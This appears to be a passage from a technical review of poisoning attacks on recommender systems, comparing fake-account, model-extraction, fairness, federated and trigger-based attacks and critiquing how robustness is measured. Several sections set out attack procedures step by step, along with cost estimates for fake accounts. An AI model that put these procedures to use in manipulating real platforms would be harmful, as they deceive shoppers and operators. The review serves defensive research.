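An attacker who can't see the real model can design fake users on a surrogate and hope they also work on the real one. Wang, Yin and colleagues measured how much less effective this makes an attack. Their attack, CLeaR, targets recommenders that use contrastive learning, an extra training task that tends to push embeddings apart. Spreading the embeddings gives obscure items a better chance of reaching users, which helps an attacker promoting one.

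The experiments used the DouBan dataset and added fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones. The surrogate was either LightGCN, which all the attacked recommenders were based on, or NGCF, a different graph-based model. The table shows the percentage of real users who had a target item in their top 50 recommendations.

| Recommender | PoisonRec | CLeaR, NGCF surrogate | CLeaR, LightGCN surrogate | CLeaR, full access |
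|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| SSL4Rec | 1.46 | 1.66 | 1.71 | 1.81 |
| SGL | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| SimGCL | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.59 |
| XSimGCL | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

The surrogate versions kept between 77 and 94 per cent of the hit ratio that CLeaR achieved with full access. In the first row, the LightGCN surrogate had the same architecture as the recommender under attack and learned from the same data, but the team trained it separately. The hit ratio fell only from 0.23 to 0.21 per cent, so the learned parameters themselves were worth little to the attacker. (For SimGCL, another table in the same paper gives the full-access result as 0.99 per cent instead of 1.59, which would put it below both surrogate versions.)

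Huang and colleagues tried a milder change, testing their attack on a NeuMF model that differed from the one they had designed it for only in the number of layers in its neural part. On MovieLens 100K with 5 per cent fake users, the attack's HR@10 fell from 1.51 to 1.50 per cent for random targets and from 2.06 to 1.41 per cent for unpopular ones.

With very few fake users, the attack could lose its advantage. On the Last.fm music data, where 1 per cent meant seven fake accounts, it reached 0.22 per cent of users when the targets were random, while the random attack reached 0.24 per cent.

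Transfer can be much worse between different kinds of recommender, as the tests of Tang and colleagues' attack in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* showed.

Wang, Yin and colleagues hid the model but let the attacker see all the training data. In a partial-data test, Huang and colleagues hid most of the ratings but not the algorithm. An attacker who lacks both the model and most of the ratings may lose more effectiveness than either experiment suggests. RecAD's grey-box attacker lacks both, but the library's main results don't include the same attacks with full knowledge for comparison, so the combined loss can't be calculated from them.

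### Learning from the recommendations

An attacker who knows little about the system can also try something and see what it recommends. PoisonRec (Song et al., 2020) does this with reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they lead to a reward.

1. A program chooses what each fake account buys.
2. The accounts make these purchases, and the shop retrains its recommender.
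3. Spy accounts record how often the target appears in their recommendations. This count is the reward.
4. The program adjusts its choices to favour purchases that earned more reward, and starts again.

The attacker doesn't need to know how the recommender works, but must wait for the shop to retrain it after each trial. A researcher can retrain a simulated recommender at any time, but if a real shop retrained once a night, 1,000 trials would take almost three years, and the purchases from failed trials might remain in the training data.

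Wang, Yin and colleagues ran PoisonRec against five recommenders on four datasets. It got the target recommended to more users than the random attack did in 15 of the 20 tests, and to fewer in the other five. On DouBan, CLeaR with a surrogate beat PoisonRec in every test (see the table above), but CLeaR's surrogate was trained on all the real interactions.

#### Copying a model through its answers

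Queries take much less time when the system is a sequential recommender, because its list responds to each new click without retraining. Yue, He and colleagues used this in 2021 for model extraction, building a surrogate from a system's outputs. Zhang, Li and colleagues follow the same approach. Their attacker starts a history with a random item, queries the recommender for the next item, adds one from the returned list to the history, and repeats. The attacker then trains the surrogate on these invented histories and the real recommendations returned for each.

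This takes about one query for each item added. Building 1,000 histories of 50 items each would take roughly 50,000 queries, which a shop might well notice. Zhang, Li and colleagues say their attacker makes a limited number of queries, but they don't give the number.

Yue and colleagues trained their surrogate to put items in the same order as the original. The 2026 method also gives each position in the list a weight. For the item $i_j$ in position $j$ of a list of length $k$, the surrogate should assign the probability

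$$p(i_j) = \frac{\exp(\alpha^{\,j-1}/\tau)}{\sum_{t=1}^{k}\exp(\alpha^{\,t-1}/\tau)}$$

A lower α puts more weight on the top of the list, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues base the formula on people's tendency to pay most attention to what comes first. Their best results came with α = 0.97 and a temperature τ of 0.5, which gives three items nearly equal weights of 35, 33 and 31 per cent. At α = 0.7 the weights would be 52, 29 and 19 per cent, and the surrogate matched the original less well. The method may therefore work for some reason other than this tendency.

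The researchers checked a surrogate by measuring how closely its top ten recommendations agreed with the original model's. The table shows the range of percentage agreement across three kinds of sequential recommender.

| Dataset | Yue and colleagues' method | Zhang, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 58–75 | 63–76 |
| Steam games | 61–72 | 72–78 |
| Amazon beauty products | 34–42 | 36–47 |

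The new method agreed more closely with the original in all nine comparisons, but on the sparse beauty data both methods got most of the top ten wrong. Each surrogate also appears to have had the same architecture as the recommender it copied, which would mean the attacker in effect knew the algorithm.

Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker uses its gradients to choose items that will raise the target's rank. The 2026 attack also uses the historical logs, preferring items that real people have chosen along with the target. For example, an attacker promoting running headphones would add sports headphones to the history and avoid an unrelated smart speaker.

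Zhang, Li and colleagues report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 in the black-box setting. Their ablation study gives lower rates on MovieLens 1M, such as 0.837 for one version of the method against BERT4Rec and 0.90 for the full method against NARM. The method improves on earlier attacks by only about 2.4 per cent on MovieLens 1M.

These success rates can't be compared with the hit ratios for fake users, because this attack adds items to the histories of real users, and its stated aim is to promote the target in the lists those altered histories produce. An attacker who can edit Ana's history has a much easier job than one who must influence her recommendations through strangers' purchases.

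#### Making do with less data

Other methods try to reduce the need for real data. FSME, a 2024 extension of Yue and colleagues' method, adds a small number of real histories to the invented ones to make extraction more efficient. *LLM4MEA* (2025) uses large language models for extraction without real data. In 2021, Fan and colleagues proposed copying real user profiles from another domain, so that an attacker could fill accounts in one shop with the profiles of customers in another.

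A language model might also simulate whole customers from general knowledge about what people buy. The seller could ask it for a keen camper's purchases and get a believable list without seeing anyone's data. But Lin and colleagues' tests showed that a believable list is not necessarily effective.

### Tests on live platforms

Huang and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Xing and colleagues attacked personalised services at YouTube, Amazon and Google and found all of them vulnerable. The attack uses cross-site request forgery. If Ana is logged in to a video site and visits a malicious web page, the page can make her browser send requests to the video site, which records them as her activity. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate model or any other user's data.

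The attacker needs Ana to visit the page, which Huang and colleagues note makes the attack hard to carry out on a large scale. Wang, Ye and colleagues add that platforms now tie accounts to email addresses and phones, and they consider attacks on real users' histories easy to detect. The 2013 result is also old enough to be weak evidence about these services today.

RecAD's survey of earlier work also mentions successful experiments on Yelp. But all the measurements of fake users and model extraction in this section come from recommenders that the researchers trained themselves on public datasets. These measurements don't show how well an attack would work against a platform that limits queries, removes suspicious accounts and changes its model.

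### Are the strong assumptions reasonable?

Wang, Yin and colleagues defend the white-box setting as a way to find the most damage an attack could do. This is a sensible aim for a defender, because a system that withstands every fully informed attacker would also withstand less informed ones. The experiments suggest that keeping the model secret offers limited protection, since CLeaR kept at least three quarters of its hit ratio when it used a surrogate.

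One white-box attack can't establish the most an attacker could achieve with full knowledge of the model, because another attack might use that knowledge better. In Wang, Yin and colleagues' results for LightGCN on MovieLens 1M, AUSH, which doesn't use the model at all, reached 0.25 per cent of users, slightly more than the 0.24 per cent reached by the white-box attack CLeaR.

The assumption that the attacker has access to the data is harder to justify. Huang and colleagues argue that ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public, so an attacker can collect them with a web crawler. This is a good argument when the recommender learns mainly from public ratings. Wang, Ye and colleagues, by contrast, say that user data is generally becoming harder to obtain because of growing concern for privacy and security.

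Many recommenders learn from purchases, clicks and viewing time, which outsiders can't see. People who write reviews may also differ from those who buy without reviewing. Hiding 70 per cent of a rating table doesn't reproduce this problem, because the visible 30 per cent is still the kind of data the recommender learns from. A more realistic experiment would train the recommender on a shop's complete purchase log and give the attacker only the public reviews. Most academic researchers don't have such a log, but a shop could run the test on its own data.

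## What is the attacker assumed to want, and with what resources?

Attackers also differ in their goals and resources. Tang and colleagues say attacks on chosen items are the most common, because attackers want to profit from what people see. The main alternative is to make everyone's recommendations less accurate, which would help a rival platform more than a seller.

A recommender can resist attacks on its overall accuracy and still be vulnerable to attacks that promote particular items. Wang, Yin and colleagues added randomly filled fake profiles to the training data of LightGCN and of four recommenders that use contrastive learning. The four kept their overall accuracy steady but recommended the attacker's items to more users than LightGCN did. An operator who tested only accuracy could therefore choose a recommender that a seller can exploit more easily.

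### Is demotion just promotion in reverse?

Some papers leave out demotion, the attempt to keep an item out of people's recommendations. Tang and colleagues mention it but don't test it, saying that "similar techniques can be used". The attacker can use the same search method, keeping the surrogate model and the gradient computed through retraining and reversing the sign of the loss, but the attack may then be much weaker.

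Fake ratings shift a popular item's average less because it has many real ratings. Suppose an attacker has 60 accounts, and a recommender predicts an item's rating by averaging the ratings it has received. A lantern with six ratings averaging 3.0 rises to 4.8 after 60 fake five-star ratings. A headlamp with 2,000 ratings averaging 4.5 falls only to 4.4 after 60 fake one-star ratings.

Many recommenders, including those that Tang and colleagues attacked, also learn only from positive actions such as purchases. Most real customers don't buy the headlamp either, so a fake customer can't demote it just by not buying it. The attacker has to promote other products until they push it off the list. If the headlamp is third in someone's top 20, 18 products must overtake it, whereas getting the lantern into the same list only requires raising the lantern's rank.

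Reversing the loss can also make the attack waste effort on users whose lists already exclude the headlamp. Tang and colleagues' loss depends on the logarithm of the target's share of a user's total exponentiated score. Cutting that share from one in a million to one in ten million therefore improves the reversed loss as much as cutting it from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. But at one in a million, the headlamp was almost certainly off the list already.

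Demoting an item is easier when it ranks near the bottom of many recommendation lists, because a drop of one or two places removes it from all of them. The damage depends on the item's starting rank, so results from promoting obscure items are little help in predicting it.

In Christakopoulou and Banerjee's experiments, the attack demoted a film for one user far more easily than for users in general. Early researchers treated demotion as a different problem from promotion. Mao and colleagues list two attacks, love/hate and reverse bandwagon, that Mobasher and colleagues designed specifically for demotion.

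### Widening the gap between groups

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, study an attacker who wants a recommender to serve men and women unequally. They suggest that a competitor might do this to damage a platform's reputation or get its owner into legal trouble. For an accuracy measure $F$ and two groups of users $G_1$ and $G_2$, they define unfairness as

$$\text{Unfair}_F = \left|\frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1}F(u)-\frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2}F(u)\right|$$

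Each fake account has a list of items and a declared gender. A program chooses the items one at a time, then the gender. At intervals it retrains a surrogate model on the real and fake data, and receives the accuracy gap as its reward. The surrogate's training penalises differences between men and women, because a real platform may use such a penalty.

The table shows some of the F1 scores, as percentages, for lists of 50. F1 combines the share of recommended items that are relevant with the share of relevant items that the system recommends.

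| Dataset | Recommender | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | NCF | 3.00 → 3.14 | 2.91 → 2.91 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| MovieLens 1M | LightGCN | 3.48 → 3.43 | 3.16 → 3.00 | 0.32 → 0.43 |
| Last.fm | NCF | 16.06 → 16.17 | 14.06 → 13.46 | 2.00 → 2.71 |
| Last.fm | LightGCN | 15.95 → 15.13 | 13.63 → 12.52 | 2.31 → 2.61 |
| Last.fm | LightGCN with fairness penalty | 15.02 → 14.06 | 14.09 → 11.57 | 0.93 → 2.49 |

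The attack widened the F1 gap between women and men in all eight of Wang and Ge's tests, but not always by making women's recommendations worse. In the first row, women's recommendations stayed as accurate as before while men's improved. The harm to women is clearest in the last row, where their F1 fell by 2.5 percentage points and men's fell by about 1.

Wang and Ge report that the attack raised the nDCG gap of recommenders with a fairness penalty by 1,260 per cent on average. Nearly all of that average comes from two tests on Last.fm, where the gaps grew from 0.05 to 1.25 points and from 0.13 to 3.41 points, or by about 2,400 and 2,500 per cent. On MovieLens the gaps grew by only 0.03 and 0.05 points.

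The attacker used a large number of fake accounts, with 180 against 6,040 real users on MovieLens (3 per cent) and 60 against 587 on Last.fm (10 per cent). More accounts did not always help. In a separate test on Last.fm, the attack worked best with 20.

When Wang and Ge also gave Tang and colleagues' attack the new goal, it widened the F1 gap in five of the eight tests and narrowed it in three. For LightGCN with the fairness penalty on Last.fm, the gap fell from 0.93 to 0.20 points. A search method that promotes items well may therefore work badly or backfire when the goal changes.

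### Reaching a chosen subgroup

In a federated recommender, each user's device keeps her history and embedding, and uploads only changes to the shared item embeddings. A server combines these changes and sends out the updated item embeddings.

*Spattack* assumes an attacker who controls a few of these devices. She can upload any changes she likes, so she doesn't need fake purchases. She wants to show an item to one group and hide it from everyone else, as a seller of health supplements might want to reach only older people. She can't see anyone's age or history, so she picks items that the group tends to use, such as medicines and walking canes, and targets everyone who has interacted with all of them.

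1. Invent ten user embeddings that fit the chosen items, and ten that fit random other items. These stand in for the target group and for everyone else.
2. Push the two sets of embeddings apart, and add similar items to the chosen ones to make the target group more distinct.
3. Change the target item's embedding so that it scores high for the first set and low for the second. Move it towards the embeddings of the chosen items, and give more weight to whichever set doesn't yet rank it as intended.
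4. Upload the changes, and repeat in the next round of training.

The table shows the percentage of each group with the target item in their top five or top ten.

| Dataset | Malicious users | Target group, top 5 | Others, top 5 | Target group, top 10 | Others, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.2% (about 2) | 100 | 6.3 | 100 | 38.4 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.1% (about 6) | 100 | 3.8 | 100 | 12.3 |
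| Steam games | 0.2% (about 7) | 100 | 6.3 | 100 | 57.7 |

Without the refinements in steps 2 and 3, the attack reached nobody on MovieLens 1M or Steam. Spattack is far more selective than two earlier attacks on MovieLens 1M, which put the item in the top five of every user, inside and outside the group.

The attack is less selective in absolute numbers. On MovieLens 100K, the target group had only seven members, while the 6.3 per cent of other users who also saw the item amounted to about 59 people, more than eight for every intended viewer. On Steam, with recommendation lists of ten items, more than half of the users outside the target group saw it too.

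### Promoting an item only after a trigger

A generative recommender gives each item a short code made of several tokens and represents a customer's history as a string of these codes. It then generates the next item's code one token at a time, instead of scoring every item in the catalogue. It keeps several of the most probable sequences as it goes, and the items with those codes form the recommendation list.

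*AlignPoison*, published in October 2026, tests whether an attacker can make such a system recommend an item after a particular trigger. The lantern seller might choose a best-selling headlamp as the trigger, so that people see her lantern just after they pick the headlamp. She injects histories that contain one or two ordinary items, then the headlamp, then the lantern.

To choose the ordinary items, called the prefix $Q$, the attack queries the recommender and gives each candidate a score:

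$$U(Q)=\phi(r(Q))^{w_r}\cdot \text{pop}(Q)^{w_p}$$

Here $r(Q)$ is the headlamp's rank after the prefix, and $\phi$ is larger for better ranks. The second factor measures how often the prefix items appear in the recommender's lists, and the exponents set the weight of each factor. A prefix scores high if many customers are likely to have it and the recommender already ranks the headlamp well after it. The attack uses high-scoring prefixes more often.

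The experiments used two sets of Amazon products and a set of short videos. The targets were obscure items, and the triggers were very popular ones. Every test history ended with the trigger. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the share of these histories for which the target appeared in the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Random prefix, no trigger, 1% | Random prefix and trigger, 0.5% | AlignPoison, 0.5% | Random prefix and trigger, 1% | AlignPoison, 1% |
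|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial products | 0.1 | 19.9 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| Short videos | 1.3 | 11.3 | 23.2 | 9.8 | 23.0 |

(The percentages in the column headings are the share of fake histories in the training data.)

For the Amazon products, most of the effect came from placing the trigger before the target. Choosing the prefix carefully added only 0.4 points on office products with 1 per cent fake histories. That choice mattered more with fewer fake histories, and it at least doubled the effect on the videos.

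*AlignPoison* acknowledges that these results don't show that the promotion happens only after the trigger. The target might also appear more often for people who never interacted with the headlamp. The test on histories without a trigger at the end measured whether recommendations stayed accurate, not how often they included the target. The results also don't show how long the effect lasts, because the test histories stop at the trigger, while a real customer keeps clicking.

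### How many accounts is 1 per cent?

Wang, Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who can register fake users equal to 1 per cent of the real ones, each with no more interactions than the average user. They describe this setting as common. It means 60 fake accounts on a platform of 6,000 users, about the size of MovieLens 1M, and 100,000 on a platform of 10 million.

The average profile length also varies, with 166 interactions on MovieLens 1M and 31 in Spattack's Steam data. The table uses both figures to convert several budgets.

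| Fake users as a share of real users | Accounts, 6,000 users | Accounts, 10 million users | Interactions, 10 million users, 31 each | Interactions, 10 million users, 166 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 180 | 300,000 | 9.3 million | 49.8 million |
| 1% | 60 | 100,000 | 3.1 million | 16.6 million |
| 0.1% | 6 | 10,000 | 310,000 | 1.66 million |
| 0.05% | 3 | 5,000 | 155,000 | 830,000 |

A 1 per cent attack budget on MovieLens 1M is about 60 accounts, which one determined person could probably run by hand. On a platform with 10 million users, the same percentage is 100,000 accounts, and running those would take an organisation with software, many internet addresses and a way around account checks.

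It is also unclear whether an attack needs the same percentage of fake accounts on a larger platform. In the averaging example, 60 fake ratings outweigh the lantern's six real ones however many customers the shop has. But a larger shop usually has more competing products, and the seller may want to reach more people. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of fake accounts fixed while increasing the platform's size.

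Whether a defence appears to work can also depend on the attacker's budget. In the Spattack experiments, a server that took the median of the uploaded changes stopped the attack on both MovieLens datasets at the budgets above. According to the paper, this defence stops working once malicious users reach 1 per cent.

### Promoting an item through another item

Mao and colleagues designed IndirectAD (2025) to work with far fewer accounts. They say that earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to more than 1 per cent of a platform's users. That claim is too broad, because Fang and colleagues' attack reached 15 per cent of users in their music data with fake accounts equal to only 0.5 per cent of users, although the recommender they tested was unusually easy to influence.

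IndirectAD promotes a trigger item that is easier to promote than the target, and ties the target to it. Unlike AlignPoison's trigger, this item doesn't have to appear in a customer's history. If campers readily accept recommendations for a headlamp, the attack promotes the headlamp to them and makes the recommender associate it with the target lantern.

1. Train a surrogate model on part of the real data.
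2. For each candidate trigger, run one round of optimisation to promote it, and record how far the attacker's loss falls. Choose the item with the largest fall.
3. Fill the fake profiles with random items, and add both the trigger and the target to each.
4. Adjust the profiles to reduce $\alpha L_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$, with α = 0.5, and restore the pair after each update.

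The purchases in step 3 move the lantern's embedding towards the headlamp's, so the lantern gains from the headlamp's promotion. The table gives the target's HR@20 in per cent when the attack is on the recommender WRMF. The figures for Tang and colleagues' attack use the 0.1 per cent budget.

| Dataset | Fake accounts at 0.1% and 0.05% | No attack | Tang and colleagues | IndirectAD, 0.1% | IndirectAD, 0.05% |
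|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 10 and 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| Amazon arts | 9 and 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Steam games | 15 and 7 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3 and 1 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 | 6.20 |

(Mao and colleagues held out half of the users when they designed the attack, so the budgets are shares of the other half.)

IndirectAD clearly helps at 0.1 per cent on the Amazon and Steam data, but it reached few people. The figures for books are all multiples of 1/1,050, so the target group probably had 1,050 members. If so, ten fake accounts reached 12 people and five reached four. The target books were also fairly popular, ranking above at least three quarters of the catalogue.

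The evidence at 0.05 per cent is weaker. On MovieLens 1M, the single fake account appears to raise the hit ratio, but Mao and colleagues' two runs without an attack differed by 0.46 points (5.36 and 5.82 per cent), more than the 0.38 points that IndirectAD gained over the second run.

In another test in the same paper, on books with randomly chosen target users, Tang and colleagues' attack has a hit ratio of 0.15 per cent at this budget and IndirectAD has 0.19 per cent. The variation between runs is large enough to explain the difference. At a budget of 0.1 per cent, the hit ratios in the same test are 0.31 and 0.74 per cent, although an earlier table, apparently for the same settings, lists 0.00 and 0.40. IndirectAD does better in both sets of results, but the 0.31 per cent figure contradicts the claim that the older attack fails completely.

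### What would the accounts cost?

Mao and colleagues cite registration limits and the cost of running accounts as reasons for a small budget, and add that platforms may check whether an account's behaviour is consistent over time. They do not put a price on any of this. A simple formula shows which costs matter most:

$$C=\frac{N}{1-d}\,(a+mc)$$

The attacker needs $N$ accounts to survive until the shop retrains its recommender, and the shop removes a share $d$ of the attacker's accounts before then. Each account costs $a$ to open and makes $m$ purchases or clicks at a net cost of $c$ each.

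The kind of behaviour a recommender learns from can affect the cost of an attack more than the number of accounts does. Suppose a shop has 10 million users and the attacker needs fake accounts equal to 0.1 per cent of that number, or 10,000. The shop removes half of them, so she must open 20,000. Suppose also, with invented prices, that each account costs $1 and each purchase costs $2 after resale and refunds. With 31 purchases per account, the attack costs $1.26 million. With four, the history length that AlignPoison uses, it costs $180,000. If the recommender learns from clicks, which are free, it costs $20,000.

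Extra computing power gains the attacker little. Mao and colleagues needed about 3.4 hours to test all 20,679 books as triggers. Testing only the 500 most popular took just over eight minutes and achieved 95.5 per cent of the full search's hit ratio.

Tang and colleagues illustrate what an attacker could gain by citing a press report that one extra star in a product's rating raises the seller's revenue by 5 to 9 per cent. A seller with sales of $1 million would take in an extra $50,000 to $90,000, enough to pay for the clicks in this example but not the purchases. However, this figure is for ratings, and a place in people's recommendations could be worth more or less.

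The formula also treats $d$ as fixed, although an attacker's choices affect how many accounts the shop finds. In the basic version of IndirectAD, every fake profile contains the same two items, so one exposed account could lead the shop to the rest. Mao and colleagues tried putting the pair in only 30 per cent of the profiles. This made the fake accounts harder to distinguish from real ones with a simple detector, but it also lowered the target's hit ratio on books from 0.74 to 0.40 per cent.

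## How is robustness measured, and can results be compared?

Researchers measure robustness in several ways. According to Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, attackers typically aim to reduce accuracy or to change the ranking of chosen items. An attack can do one without the other, so it can look harmless on one measure and severe on another.

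### The main measures

To measure damage to accuracy, researchers train the recommender once on clean data and once on attacked data. If a score such as nDCG@K or HR@K is $M$ for the clean model and $M'$ for the attacked one, the relative change is

$$\Delta M = \frac{|M'-M|}{M}$$

The survey *Robust Recommender System* measures robustness by the absolute percentage change in accuracy under attack, so a rise counts against a model as much as a fall. In the survey's tests on news data, the nDCG@20 of SASRec, a sequential recommender, fell from 6.50 to 6.34 under attack, or by 2.46 per cent. With a defence called LoRec, it rose from 6.52 to 6.72, or by 3.07 per cent. By this measure, the defended model is less robust than the undefended one.

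For attacks that promote an item, researchers compare the target's HR@K before and after the attack. Some report only the later figure, because they choose unpopular targets that start near zero. Omitting the earlier figure is misleading when targets start higher, as in one of Mao and colleagues' MovieLens tests, where the targets reached more than 5 per cent of users without an attack.

If the system predicts star ratings, researchers can use the prediction shift, which Cheng and colleagues define for an item $i$ as

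$$PS_i = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\left(\hat r'_{ui}-\hat r_{ui}\right)$$

Here $\hat r_{ui}$ and $\hat r'_{ui}$ are user $u$'s predicted ratings before and after the attack. If the lantern's average prediction rises from 2.0 to 3.5 stars, the shift is 1.5. But nobody will see the lantern if every customer has ten products with higher predicted ratings.

Another approach compares the recommendation lists themselves. The Jaccard similarity of an old list $L$ and a new list $L'$ is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in the two together:

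$$J(L,L') = \frac{|L\cap L'|}{|L\cup L'|}$$

Two lists of ten that differ in one product have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82. Jaccard similarity ignores order. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account by comparing the top one, the top two and so on, with more weight on the early comparisons. (The survey's formula stops at K, so with its recommended setting two identical lists of ten score 0.65 instead of 1.)

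Studies of fake-account detectors use precision and recall:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{fake accounts flagged}}{\text{all accounts flagged}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{fake accounts flagged}}{\text{all fake accounts}}$$

There is also a measure of how much a defence helps, called robustness improvement. Cheng and colleagues give it as

$$RI = 1-\frac{HR_{\text{defence}}-HR_{\text{clean}}}{HR_{\text{attack}}-HR_{\text{clean}}}$$

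If an attack raises the target's hit ratio from 1 to 5 per cent and a defence lowers it to 3 per cent, Cheng and colleagues' formula gives an improvement of 0.5. *Robust Recommender System* has $HR_{\text{attack}}-HR_{\text{defence}}$ in the denominator, which gives 0 for the same defence. Both surveys credit the measure to Wu and colleagues, so one formula is probably a misprint. Cheng and colleagues' version makes more sense because the other divides by zero when a defence has no effect.

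### A successful attack that barely affects accuracy

Suppose a shop has 10,000 real customers and hides one of each customer's purchases for testing. Its recommender ranks the hidden purchase in the top ten for 3,000 customers and a seller's lantern in the top ten for 10. The seller then adds 100 fake accounts. After retraining, the lantern is in the top ten for 800 real customers, and the other products keep their order.

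The lantern enters 790 lists and pushes one product off each. Suppose that in 16 of those lists, the displaced product was the customer's hidden purchase.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HR@10 of hidden purchases | 30.00% | 29.84% |
| HR@10 of the lantern | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Average Jaccard similarity to the old list | | 0.986 |

Accuracy falls by 0.5 per cent in relative terms, while the lantern reaches 80 times as many people. List similarity also barely changes, because nine in ten customers have the same list as before.

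Suppose a detector flags 120 accounts, including 60 of the 100 fake ones. Its precision is 50 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. Neither figure measures how many customers still see the lantern after the shop removes the flagged accounts, and the 40 remaining fake accounts may be enough to keep it on most of the lists.

### A formal definition

*Robust Recommender System* defines robustness as a limit on how much performance can change:

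$$\left|f_{D^+}(D^-)-f_{D^++\Delta}(D^-)\right|\le\tau \quad \text{for every } \Delta \text{ with } \lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon$$

The training data are $D^+$, the test data are $D^-$, and $f_{D^+}(D^-)$ is the test performance of a model trained on $D^+$. The attacker changes the training data by Δ within the budget ε, and τ is the largest acceptable change in performance. (The survey uses two forms of the letter epsilon for the budget and the tolerance, which are easy to mix up.)

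The definition covers every change within the budget. Suppose a shop claims that no attack within the budget can change nDCG by more than 0.01. Three attacks lower it by 0.002, 0.004 and 0.006, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. If a fourth lowers it by 0.015, the claim is false. The worst result from any set of tested attacks is only a lower bound on the worst possible damage.

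Trying every attack is feasible only for toy systems. In a shop with five products, one fake account has 32 possible purchase histories, so a researcher could test them all by retraining the model 32 times. On MovieLens 1M, an account that rates 166 of the 3,706 films can choose them in about $10^{293}$ ways.

A mathematical proof can cover all of these cases at once. One technique, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input, but this is difficult with a recommender's discrete features, according to the survey. The survey's guarantee for factorisation machines covers changed inputs to a trained model, so it doesn't establish robustness to changed training data.

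The definition also leaves the performance measure open. If $f$ is HR@10 for hidden purchases and τ is 0.01, the shop in the lantern example passes, because its hit ratio fell by only 0.0016. An operator worried about sellers would need to use the target's hit ratio as $f$.

### Why studies can rank the same attacks differently

Two studies that use the same measure may still disagree about which attack is strongest.

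A dataset's name doesn't fully identify the data. MovieLens 1M has about a million ratings, but the version that Wang, Ye and colleagues use in RecAD has 567,533. They kept only users and films with at least ten interactions, but their version has only 90 fewer users and four fewer films than the original, so they presumably also dropped low ratings, a common way to turn star ratings into records of what people liked. "Last.fm" has 1,892 users in RecAD, 2,847 in the 2020 study of multi-step attacks and 587 in Wang and Ge's fairness study. *Robust Recommender System* counted more than 50 datasets in the research it covers, nearly half of which appear in only one paper each.

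Filtering a dataset can favour some attacks over others. If researchers remove users with few purchases, the remaining histories are fuller, which helps an attacker who trains a surrogate model but not one who picks items at random. Merra and his colleagues found that the density of the data also affects how much damage perturbed embeddings do.

The choice of target can affect whether two attacks look equally effective. *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function* (2024) compares ways of altering real users' histories on MovieLens 1M. The table shows the target's nDCG@10 for the two strongest methods, Replace and INFAttack, against two sequential recommenders.

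| Recommender | Target's popularity | No attack | Replace | INFAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | High | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.639 |
| NARM | Middle | 0.037 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| NARM | Low | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| SASRec | High | 0.217 | 0.651 | 0.931 |
| SASRec | Middle | 0.034 | 0.140 | 0.189 |
| SASRec | Low | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.121 |

A researcher who tested NARM only with moderately popular targets would call the methods equal. With popular targets, INFAttack is far ahead.

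Researchers can rank the target against the whole catalogue or, to save computation, against a random sample of it. Suppose a catalogue has 10,000 products. Attack A lifts the lantern to 500th place for everyone. Attack B lifts it to 5th place for a tenth of customers and leaves it at 5,000th for the rest. Against the whole catalogue, A has an HR@10 of zero and B has 10 per cent. Against a sample of 99 other products, only about five will typically rank above the lantern under attack A, so it makes the top ten about 97 per cent of the time. Attack B stays at 10 per cent. Sampling has reversed the order of the attacks. (The RecAD paper doesn't state which method its authors used.)

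The attack budget also matters, including the length of each fake profile. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) budgets the share of controlled users separately from the number of actions per user, and varies the share while fixing the number of actions at 15.

The effect of target choice can also depend on the budget. At the smallest budget Huang and colleagues tried on MovieLens 100K, their attack reached 0.34 per cent of users with random targets and 0.07 per cent with unpopular ones. At the largest budget, it did better with unpopular targets.

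An attacker's access to data can also change how attacks rank. This may be why the bandwagon attack fell behind the random attack in Huang and colleagues' partial-data test. *Spattack* criticises earlier studies for assuming that attackers can access all or a large part of the interaction histories, when such data are often private or spread across many devices.

Results also depend on how long the recommender trains. In *Robust Recommender System*'s comparison of defences, undefended matrix factorisation has a clean nDCG@20 of 0.69, compared with 4.57 in the survey's separate test with accidental clicks on the same news dataset. According to a note to the first comparison, longer training pushed the target's scores so low that the defences became hard to compare, so the team used a shorter training schedule from earlier work. The shorter training probably accounts for most of the gap. If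 so, the defences were compared on a much weaker recommender than a news site would run, and a fully trained one may hardly have needed a defence against this attack.

Most studies retrain the recommender once and measure the result immediately. Wang, Gao and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024) that new data may dilute the fake data over time. An attack that looks best after one update could therefore become less effective than one that works more slowly but lasts longer.

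Finally, training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different models. Huang and colleagues trained each attacked recommender 30 times and averaged the results, because a single run was too unstable. The same problem affects comparisons of recommendation lists. In the survey's tests of undefended matrix factorisation, accuracy changed by 2.9 per cent, but the new first recommendation came from the user's old top 50 for only 71 per cent of users. Some of that turnover may come from retraining alone. Comparing two models trained on the same clean data would show how much.

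### Three shared libraries

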